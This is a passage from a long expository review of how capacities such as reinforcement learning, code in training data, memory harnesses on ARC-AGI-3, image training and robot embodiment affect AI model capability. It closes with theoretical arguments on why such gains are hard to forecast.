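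It appears that models can learn to combine skills if they are trained on tasks that require the combination, but that practising each skill separately often isn't enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such combinations as new abilities because the base model could do the parts but did not combine them. Yue and colleagues would count a combination as new only if the base model would not have produced it in a few hundred tries.

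The dispute had not ended by late 2026. A February review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the effect of reinforcement learning as highly dependent on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), from November, concludes that this training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. This supports the elicitation view for arithmetic, which base models have already been trained on extensively, but does not contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues found on harder problems.

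Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones affects how well a developer can predict the result of training. If it only brings out existing ones, giving the base model hundreds of attempts should reveal roughly what the trained model will be able to do. If training also makes some tasks near the edge of the model's competence newly solvable, this forecast would be too low for those tasks. The distinction matters less to users, because a correct solution that appears once in 200 attempts is little use unless someone can recognise it. Training that makes the model produce that solution on the first attempt still improves its capability.

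### Program code in training data

Programs consist of precise steps that depend on one another, so training on them might teach a model to reason about other subjects. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models of up to 2.8 billion parameters trained with and without code. Including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. Performance on programming rose about twelvefold.

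When code replaces other text in training data, its benefit is hard to separate from the harm of losing that text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore tried two designs. One kept the total amount of data constant and replaced text with code. The other kept the amount of text constant and added code. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, but it could hurt performance on grammar and knowledge of the world. In both papers, code helped with some kinds of reasoning, but the results differ for general knowledge, where the effect probably depends on the mixture of code and text.

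Code in the training data may also help indirectly. DeepSeek thinks that the mathematics and code in its base model's data allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select. The results of Zhang and colleagues make this credible, since their models could not transfer skills to settings that were almost absent from the original data. If so, code could add a few points to a base model's scores and many more to those of a model that later learns to reason at length. Measuring this would require training two base models, one with code and one without, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. The early studies could not detect such an effect because their models were too small and too simply trained.

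### Memory between moves

Changing a model's harness is cheaper than retraining the model and leaves it unchanged. The best-known comparison of harnesses uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve every game, but all the leading AI models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

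In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's system for managing context, which is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next word. The Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue.

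OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without these features. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra also suggest that these features help.

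ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. The gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one on the Provider Adapter. Extra reasoning seems to compensate partly for lost memory, since a model can work out again what it has forgotten. Astra had little left to gain from extra reasoning when its memory was preserved, although the games may have been too easy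 at that point to show a benefit.

Memory, not the ability to understand the games, was therefore the main bottleneck on the Standard harness. It is less clear which kind of memory mattered. With reasoning effort set to none, there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still added more than 60 points. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have helped a great deal. Testing one feature at a time would show how much each one helped.

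The scoring also exaggerates the gap. The Decoder reports that each level is scored by dividing the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result, with a maximum score of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many moves as the human scores 1%, and one that completes every level with 26% more moves scores about 63%. Astra's lower score could therefore reflect wasted moves as well as unsolved levels.

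OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on. A model trained with only its own notes might write better notes and lose fewer points. The 36 points measure how much Astra loses without its usual memory, which could be more than another model would gain from acquiring it.

Some harnesses contain human solutions to a particular task, so scores achieved with them are a poor guide to a model's general ability. The Decoder reports that a handmade harness helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Preserving reasoning and summarising history require no knowledge of any game, so they are more likely to help with other long tasks. Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according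 to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. How much of that gain would carry over to other tasks depends on how closely Nvidia fitted the harness to these games.

TNW also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Astra did not improve on every test. It scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's broad index in use at the launch, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse on some tests of long-context reasoning. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

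The effect of tools is harder to assess from these experiments. In a third harness, Astra could write and run programs. It built a maze solver for one game, then added code for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Astra could evidently use the tools, but there was no matched run that differed only in access to them, so the number of points they added is unknown.

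### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models can't yet replace office workers mainly because they don't retain what they learn from one session to the next. A new employee is often of little use at first but becomes valuable over several months by learning from feedback and noticing their own mistakes. A model may learn a user's preferences during a conversation, but it starts the next one without them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview later that year that he also considered this lack of continual learning a serious defect, though he listed others, such as weak computer use.

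Patel compared the usual remedy, giving the model better instructions, to teaching the saxophone through written advice. The teacher lets one student try to play, sends them away at the first mistake and writes advice for the next student. No student would learn to play by reading the advice, however good it became. On this view, a model's parameters have to change as it works, as people's brains presumably do.

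One reply to Patel is that a model may not need to change its parameters if it can reread what happened. A long context can hold far more text than a person can keep in mind, and a model can write notes or summaries when it runs out of space. Patel had anticipated this reply and thought summaries might work in software engineering, where much of what matters is already written down, but would lose too much elsewhere. Even in programming, he had seen a model undo an improvement because its summary left out the reason for it.

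Results on ARC-AGI-3 give the reply some support. Astra learned unfamiliar rules without changes to its parameters and, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. In its notes, it developed a shorthand for positions, objects and planned moves that ARC Prize found unusually precise. In OpenAI's experiment, a model that kept a summary of its history played better than one that lost the oldest part. Models that can do this can take on tasks lasting hours without a new way of learning.

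But each game is short, and its rules can be stated in a few sentences. Patel's worker learns over months, and much of what they learn, such as which colleague to trust or how a client likes to hear bad news, is hard to write down. Brief tests detect this weakness poorly, as Jon's above-average IQ showed. A fairer experiment would give hundreds of related assignments to three copies of the same model. One would start afresh each time, one would keep its notes, and one would update its parameters. If the copy that kept notes did as well on the last assignments as the copy that updated its parameters, continual learning would not be a separate bottleneck. The ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible with either outcome.

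The table summarises the main comparisons.

| Capacity added | Design | Gain | Spread to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | *DeepSeek-R1*: one model before and after reinforcement learning | AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% | In a second version, gains in science and factual questions but almost none in following format instructions |
| Mathematical reasoning, learned from rewards | Huan and colleagues: trained copy against base model | Mathematics average from 27.7 to 53.8 | About 10 points in other reasoning without the planning test, and 7.5 on tasks that need little reasoning |
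| Mathematical reasoning, learned by imitation | Huan and colleagues: same problems and base model | Mathematics average from 27.7 to 49.8 | About 1 point in other reasoning without the planning test, and a loss of 25 on tasks that need little reasoning |
| Reasoning over more steps | Zhang and colleagues: small models with known training data | Up to 42% on pass@128 | To longer problems, and to new settings that made up at least 1% of the original data |
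| Combining two solutions | *Composition-RL*: training on paired against single problems | Chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% in the smallest model | Also to standard tests |
| Experience of program code | Aryabumi and colleagues: training with and without code | About twelvefold in programming | Up to 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge, in relative terms |
| Memory between moves, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI: same model, two harnesses, public games | From 13.3% to 38.3% | Not measured |
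| Memory between moves, GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize: same model at maximum effort, two harnesses | From 62.7% to 98.6% | Not measured |

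## Experiments that give AI models sight, sound or a body

Unlike memory and tools, which help a model make better use of information it already receives, senses and a body could give it information that nobody has written down. Some researchers think a system needs this information to be generally intelligent. Others think people have already put most of what their senses taught them into text. Researchers can now test part of this dispute by training two matching models, one with images and one without. Testing the effect of a body is harder because robot experiments usually measure how well the robot moves, not what else it has learned.

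### The case for senses and a body

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem: how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves and not only to the people who read them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) discusses his best-known illustration, a Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word, finds only more Chinese words, looks those up, and never gets to anything they understand.

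*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's solution, which is to connect a basic set of words directly to the senses and build the rest by combining them. For instance, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse". On this view, a system might need only a little sensory experience to understand a lot of text.

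Harnad's argument is about meaning, so it doesn't predict that a model without senses will do badly on written tests. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. One tests only conversation, while the other also requires a robot that can deal with the things it talks about. The published article argues that language models completely lack grounding, and suggests that regularities in language itself, at a large enough scale, explain some of their apparent coherence.

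The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around the same time, on more practical grounds, that movement and sensing were the difficult part of intelligence. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, but language and expert knowledge followed quickly. Machines could pass professional exams before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, so movement does seem difficult, but they evidently did not have to master it first.

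Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and left to found his own company, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 115 trillion bytes of visual data, based on 16,000 waking hours and roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That is similar to the amount of text developers use to train a large language model. LeCun wants to train systems on video and have them predict an abstract description of what happens next, since nobody could predict every pixel. Such a system could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

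The number of bytes of visual data a child receives is a poor measure of how much the child learns from seeing, because one moment usually looks much like the last. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful because it contains the regularities a learner has to find. But children blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still learn to reason.

A more general reply is that text already contains much of what the senses would teach. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can use the experience of the people who wrote its training text without having any itself. This should work only where the text contains enough consistent and accurate examples. A model could easily learn from text that a dropped glass breaks, but perhaps not how firmly to hold a wet one. If so, models trained only on text should be weakest on the parts of experience that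 people rarely describe.

### How models and people rate the same words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested roughly this prediction on about 4,400 English words. Thousands of people had already rated these words in two surveys. One asked about general properties, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad and how easy it is to imagine. The other asked how much people experience what the word stands for through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

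The researchers gave almost the same instructions to four models released in 2023. They asked how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it, for example, because the models otherwise replied that they had no body. People also disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how much each model agreed with individual people to how much people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of properties for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

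| Model | Trained on images | General properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did better on general properties than on the senses or movement. When Xu and colleagues looked at which words each model treated as similar, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on movement than on the senses, while the two Google models did about equally poorly on both. They suggest that people describe movements less often than sights or sounds, or that ideas about movement depend more on having a body.

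They also found signs that images helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for properties closely related to vision, and how closely a property was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. In an early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with average human ratings of how strongly people experience a thing by sight rose from 0.27 in GPT-3.5 to 0.76 in GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome this kind of comparison as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts.

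The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on images very well, though. OpenAI changed much more than the training images between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and has not published the details. GPT-4 also matched people on taste and on sensations inside the body, which pictures hardly convey. Gemini was trained on images too, but it did not match people on any sense, and the relationship with vision accounted for only 26% of the variation in its improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their conclusion that models still struggle with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its result also suggests that a good enough text model doesn't need images to do well on this test.

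Some of the models' difficulty may come from failing to use what they know. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of sensory and motor associations. The models may have learned how people use the rating scale, or become better at drawing on knowledge they had already picked up from text, since a few thousand numbers cannot teach a model what it is like to kick a ball.

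Researchers have studied sound less than sight in these experiments. Among the 18 properties, GPT-4 fell furthest short of human agreement on hearing, and it was trained on text and images but apparently not on sound recordings. This result would be expected if each sense provides information that text omits, but one model's result on one property is weak evidence.

Word-rating tests also measure how closely a model resembles people rather than what it can do. A model could misjudge how much people use their torso to experience a flower and still be excellent at botany. Matching people's ratings doesn't guarantee that a model thinks about a word as people do, either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's, even though abstract words should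 depend least on the senses.

### Training the same model with and without images

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes the stricter test of looking for measurable differences between models with and without grounding. It argues that if there are none, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question being studied. The best way to find out is to train two models that differ only in whether they see pictures, then test both on text.

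*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models of six sizes trained on 250 billion tokens of text with others trained on the same text plus up to 75 billion tokens of images with captions and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same. The models trained on images did better on questions about mazes and maps described in words, and their lead grew with model size.

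These models had also been trained on more text and with more computing power, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. The next experiment in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that had the same design and were trained on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures, while the other received meaningless padding of the same length.

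The two performed almost identically on ordinary text. Their errors in predicting the next word differed by 0.006% on average, and their average scores on 15 general language benchmarks were also close. They differed in spatial reasoning, which the researchers tested with 15 other benchmarks that contained no pictures.

| Text-only test | Trained with images | Trained with padding |
|---|---|---|
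| Spatial reasoning, smallest model | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Spatial reasoning, largest model | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Planning how to rearrange blocks, largest model | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Building towers of 5 to 12 blocks, largest model | 16.6% | 13.0% |

The advantage in the largest model was greatest and most consistent for planning, navigation and keeping track of where things are. Averaged over training, the advantage was close to zero for geometry, physical common sense and simple spatial relations, tasks that a model can often solve with verbal rules or facts it has read.

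The models also made different mistakes when planning. The one trained with padding produced 1,121 plans that followed the rules but did not reach the goal, compared with 523 for the one trained with images. But the latter was about twice as likely to attempt an impossible move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. Wu and colleagues think that images may have helped it organise the goal arrangement, but not carry out each step reliably.

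A benefit of about four points is small compared with the effect of size. Even without pictures, the largest model scored almost 25 points higher than the smallest. The benefit was also irregular, at 3.6 points for the second-smallest model and about 1.2 for two larger ones, and repeating the training might give different figures. The largest model used only 3 billion parameters at a time and was trained on far less data than today's leading models, so it is hard to say whether the benefit would grow or disappear at their scale.

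LeCun could fairly object that this is not the experiment he has in mind, because the models were given still images and had to predict only words. They never had to predict what a scene would look like a second later, or what would happen if they pushed something. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that any visual training makes a model more generally intelligent, but only weak evidence about training on video.

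Training on images also makes a model learn text less efficiently. In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated that a model trained on 30 tokens of image data for every 100 of text needs about 17% more computing power to predict text as well as a model trained on text alone. For a developer with a fixed budget, adding images would therefore improve the model's spatial reasoning somewhat but slightly weaken its other abilities.

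Images can also be added after a model has learned language. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that adding examples with images and other non-text material at this stage did not reduce performance on text. When these examples included written-out reasoning, performance on text improved on average over a model trained only on text reasoning. But the added examples also contained more reasoning in words, which could have caused the improvement. The researchers trained the text-only versions once and the others three times, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

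### Removing a trace of vision from a finished model

If training with images changes how a model reasons about space, some of that change should be visible inside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for it with an ablation. At each layer, a model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged the representations of text and of images and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v, with length 1. While the model answered questions in text, they removed the part of h that lay along this direction:

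new h = h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that involves following navigation instructions to work out where one ends up. Accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6 points. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the damage. Accuracy also fell on other tasks that call for imagining a scene, such as mental rotation and paper folding.

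Chameleon evidently uses something related to vision when it reasons about space in words. But the 27.6-point drop may overstate how much worse a model without visual training would be, because Chameleon had lost something it had learned to rely on, as GPT-6 Astra had without its usual memory. A model that never saw a picture might have found another method. The much smaller gap between Wu and colleagues' paired models is a better estimate of what images contribute.

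It is also unclear how much of this structure comes from images. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text model of similar design, lowered its score by only 2 points, and the researchers conclude that visual training introduced the dependence in Chameleon. But Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch, so a direction that matters in Chameleon may have no particular meaning in LLaMA. The text-only versions of Qwen, another model family, already showed a similar pattern, with scores falling 18.5 to 34 points more on spatial tasks than on the comparison tasks. Visual training strengthened this pattern. Text alone can apparently give a model much of the same spatial structure, as people who doubt that models need senses would expect.

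### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model extends a model that understands images and text so that it can control a robot. One example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple". It converts patches of the image and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers and processes them together. It then produces eight whole numbers, where a language model would produce the next word. One number indicates whether to stop, three set how far the robot's hand moves in each direction, three set how it turns, and one sets how far the gripper opens.

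Each movement number has 256 possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 cm either way, one step would be about 0.8 mm. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Some later models produce a series of smooth movements at once, because waiting for a large model between movements makes a robot slow and jerky.

Models that control robots learn mainly from demonstrations. People operate robots by remote control while a computer records the images and movements, and the model is trained to predict what the operator did. RT-2 also learned from images and text on the web. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mostly from robot data. RT-2 was also a far larger model, so web data may not explain the whole improvement. The RT-2 paper notes that the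 web data taught the robot no new movements, but that the robot learned to apply the movements it had already practised to more things.

More recent robots show a similar division. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on chores in homes it had not seen before. The model did worse at the chores when it was trained without data from other kinds of robot, while removing web data mainly made it worse with unfamiliar objects. Data from one kind of robot can therefore help a model control another, but the skill it improved here was still movement.

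Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, is closer to LeCun's proposal. It trained on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict what happens next. It could then pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new laboratories by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing the best one. This is good evidence that a learned world model can guide action, but weaker evidence that intelligence needs a body, because nearly all of the training was watching video.

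All these experiments measured how well a robot did physical tasks. Tests of an older Google model, PaLM-E (2023), provide some evidence about how training on images and robot tasks affects language ability. After this training, the smallest version lost about 87% of its performance at generating language, and the largest lost about 4%. Most of the added training data did not come from robots, so robot experience may not have caused the loss, but there was no sign of a general improvement either.

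A fairer test would borrow Wu and colleagues' design. One model would learn from robot recordings that include the commands sent to the motors, and an otherwise identical model would learn from the same recordings with the commands removed. If the first model did better on written questions about physics or planning, acting would have taught it something that watching had not. *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction* gives "heavy" and "hot" as examples of properties that a system cannot experience without sensors, so it would make sense to look for a difference on questions about weight and temperature.

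### Learning from a body and acting through one

A body can contribute to capability by teaching a system something or by letting it do something, and arguments about embodiment often fail to distinguish the two. If a company connects an AI model that designs batteries to a robotic laboratory, the model can now build a battery, even if it has learned nothing. After a few hundred failed batteries, it may also have become better at designing them.

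Researchers could separate the two effects by disconnecting the laboratory and testing whether the model still designs better batteries on paper than it did before it had access. If it does, it has learned from the laboratory; otherwise, the laboratory only let it act.

Wu and colleagues tested their models' spatial reasoning without pictures. The gain from sight was still about four points, though there was no overall gain in language. The benefit was clearer when pictures were available. When text came with an image, the model that could see the image had an advantage of about 8% in predicting the words at the largest training budgets, and this advantage grew steadily with computing power. On text without images, the advantage was practically zero.

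The evidence that a body lets a model do more is much stronger than the evidence that it helps the model learn. A robot arm lets a model move objects it otherwise could not. None of the robot experiments above found that physical experience made a model better at unrelated tasks, though they were not designed to test this. Until someone tests it properly, the claim that general intelligence requires a body rests mostly on analogies with animals and children. Even among children there are exceptions, such as those with spinal muscular atrophy who have never walked but reason normally.

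How much a system gains from being able to act physically depends on whether people are available to help it. A model that can send messages can ask a technician to mix two chemicals or pay a factory to make a part, so a robot arm adds little beyond speed and lower cost. If nobody is willing to help, the model may be unable to carry out its plans without the arm. An experiment in a laboratory full of helpful engineers would therefore underestimate how much a body contributes to a system that has to work alone.

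Acting can also produce knowledge that reading cannot. Text and video record what people have already observed, so a system can't look up how a new alloy behaves under stress, but it can find out if it is able to run the test. This is the best reason to expect a body to improve general abilities eventually, and it applies to instruments and laboratories at least as much as to arms and legs.

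## Arguments that the effect of a new capacity is hard to foresee

The experiments on AI models measured the contribution of capacities that had already been added. A developer who is about to give a system a longer memory or a robot arm would like to know the effect in advance. Several theoretical arguments suggest that this effect is hard to predict, even for someone who knows the system well. There are good replies to all of these arguments, but they usually depend on facts that nobody has measured yet.

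### One weak capacity can hold back the rest

In some tasks, people can make up for a weakness. Prunty and colleagues, who ran the Cambridge study of AI and work, give the example of someone who tends to forget what they meant to do later but gets by with careful planning. In other tasks, this is harder. For example, someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive if they don't remember how to work the controls.

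Prunty and colleagues use one formula for both kinds of task. For each capacity that a task needs, they take the level the system has and subtract the level the task demands. This gives a margin, m, which is negative if the system falls short. They then combine the margins into a single number, z:

z = a − (1/τ) log(mean of e^(−τm))

The chance of success is the logistic function of z, or 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 50% when z is 0 and approaches 100% as z grows. The constant a raises or lowers success on all tasks alike. τ (tau) sets how much the weakest capacity matters. The formula averages the margins when τ is close to 0, so a strength can fully offset a weakness, but it counts only the smallest margin when τ is very large.

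Suppose a is 0, τ is 1, and a task needs language, memory and planning. The system's margins are 3 for language, 3 for memory and −2 for planning. The values of e^(−m) are 0.05, 0.05 and 7.39, and their mean is 2.50, so z is −0.91 and the chance of success is 29%. The table shows how that chance changes if a developer improves one capacity by 2.

| System | Success with τ = 1 | Success with plain averaging |
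|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 79% |
| Better planning | 73% | 88% |
| Better language | 29% | 88% |

With plain averaging, both upgrades are equally good. With τ at 1, better planning adds 44 points and better language adds almost nothing. A second planning upgrade would raise success to 93%, but a third would raise it only to 96%, because planning would no longer be the bottleneck. As with the household robots, a capacity's contribution depends on what else the system has.

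However, a contribution can depend on the circumstances and still be predictable. Anyone who knows the margins and the formula can calculate every number in the table before building anything. Prunty and colleagues draw a comparison with high jumping, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps you predict her next jump more than knowing that she has cleared the bar in 85% of her attempts. Bottlenecks make some forecasts easier, because improving anything other than the weakest capacity will probably achieve little.

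The forecaster also has to know τ, and the forecast depends heavily on it. The original system succeeds 79% of the time if strengths fully offset weaknesses, 29% if τ is 1, and 12% if only the weakest capacity counts. Prunty and colleagues chose 1 after simulating 20 agents with known capacities and testing how well they could recover those capacities from the agents' answers using five values of τ. For the capacity that was hardest to recover, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.76 with τ at 1 and lower with the other four values.

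This is a sensible way to choose a setting for a measurement, but the formula was built into the simulations, so they aren't evidence that real tasks follow it. Prunty and colleagues leave testing that to future work. To score how well AI models suited particular kinds of work, they used a different rule, a weighted geometric mean, which lets strengths partly offset weaknesses.

### Limits outside the system

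A bottleneck can also lie outside the system. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes, for instance, gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He lists five factors that could limit what a very intelligent system achieves:

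- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so a biologist has to wait for results however quickly she thinks.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
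- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down the use of new technology.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

Amodei was writing about AI that surpasses people in most fields, but the same factors affect what a single capacity adds. Better planning would probably help a programmer more than it would a doctor running a drug trial, because the programmer can test a plan in seconds, while the doctor may have to follow patients for five years.

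Amodei's main reply to his own list is that intelligence can find ways around most of these limits, though not physical laws. For example, biologists might learn to answer a question in a test tube that used to require live animals. This makes forecasting harder because a month-long trial measures how much a new capacity adds while the old limits still apply, and the contribution could be much larger a few years later. The trial's results could fit both the expectation that the limits will hold and the expectation that the system will get around them.

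People can also agree that something will limit an AI system without agreeing on what it is. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, quotes a participant in a workshop on how fast AI might improve itself. The participant was struck by how confident people were in opposite answers. Some expected one system to pull ahead before society could adapt, while others expected progress slow enough for several systems to emerge. The participant then asked what the key limiting factor would be.

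### Small improvements on long tasks

An improvement that looks minor on a short test can determine whether a system completes a long job. Suppose a job has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole job fail. If the steps are independent, the system completes the job with probability p^n. A system that is 90% reliable on each step will complete a 20-step job 12% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable will complete it 82% of the time.

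| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A developer who tests a better working memory on single steps might see reliability rise from 99% to 99.9% and think the improvement hardly worthwhile. But the same change would raise success on 100-step jobs from 37% to 90%. Users who give the system only such jobs might think it had suddenly gained a new ability.

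Someone who measures reliability per step can use the formula to predict the jump, but the formula assumes that steps are independent, which they rarely are. Mistakes tend to cluster, since a system that misunderstands a job will get many of its steps wrong. In an extreme case, a system might average 90% per step because it does nine jobs out of ten perfectly and gets every step of the tenth wrong. It would then complete 90% of 20-step jobs, instead of the 12% the formula predicts. If its average rose to 99% in the same way, it would complete only 9 points more of them, instead of the predicted 70.

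Systems can also repair mistakes. Suppose that a system is 90% reliable per step, notices 80% of its mistakes, and can retry each of those steps once. Its reliability per step rises by 7 points, to 97%, but its success on 20-step jobs rises by 45 points, from 12% to 57%. Brief tests would therefore make the ability to notice one's own mistakes look much less important than it is.

Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a job has 19 steps, each of which a system gets right 99% of the time, and one step that it gets right 30% of the time, the system will complete the job about 25% of the time. Making the 19 easy steps perfect would raise this only to 30%.

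Long tasks therefore do not have to produce sudden jumps. But to predict how much a capacity will help with them, a forecaster needs to know how mistakes cluster, how many the system notices and how many it can undo. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that tests of self-monitoring are among the most lacking, so it is particularly hard to find out how many mistakes a system notices.

### More combinations than anyone can test

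Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties form 45 pairs and, since a system can have or lack each one, 1,024 possible sets (2^10). Testing one set a week would take about 20 years, and the first results would be out of date long before the testing ended. The 18 capacities in the Cambridge questionnaire give more than 262,000 sets. These figures are too low, because capacities also come in degrees. In practice, a developer usually adds a new capacity to one or two systems and learns nothing about the rest.

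Two capacities can achieve much more together than their separate effects would suggest. Under the Cambridge formula, with τ at 1 and margins of 3 for language, −2 for memory and −2 for planning, the system succeeds 17% of the time. Improving either memory or planning by 2 raises this to 26%. Improving both raises it to 59%, which is more than twice the two separate gains combined, so a developer who tried one upgrade at a time might reasonably give up on both.

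Most interactions may be small, however. Statisticians who design industrial experiments often assume that single factors matter most, that pairs matter less, and that the extra effect of larger groups is negligible. On this assumption, all 1,024 results depend on only 56 numbers: a starting level, ten separate effects and 45 pair effects. A standard design can estimate these from 128 systems, or fewer if the developer needs only some of the pair effects.

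It is unclear how well this assumption fits the capacities of an intelligent system. Even small interactions can add up when there are 45 of them. If each changed the total by one point, they would add 45 points if they all helped, but would typically change the total by only about 7 points if they were equally likely to help or hurt. The formula also suggests that interactions are large when a task has more than one bottleneck, so the reply is weakest for these tasks, where the bottleneck argument is strongest.

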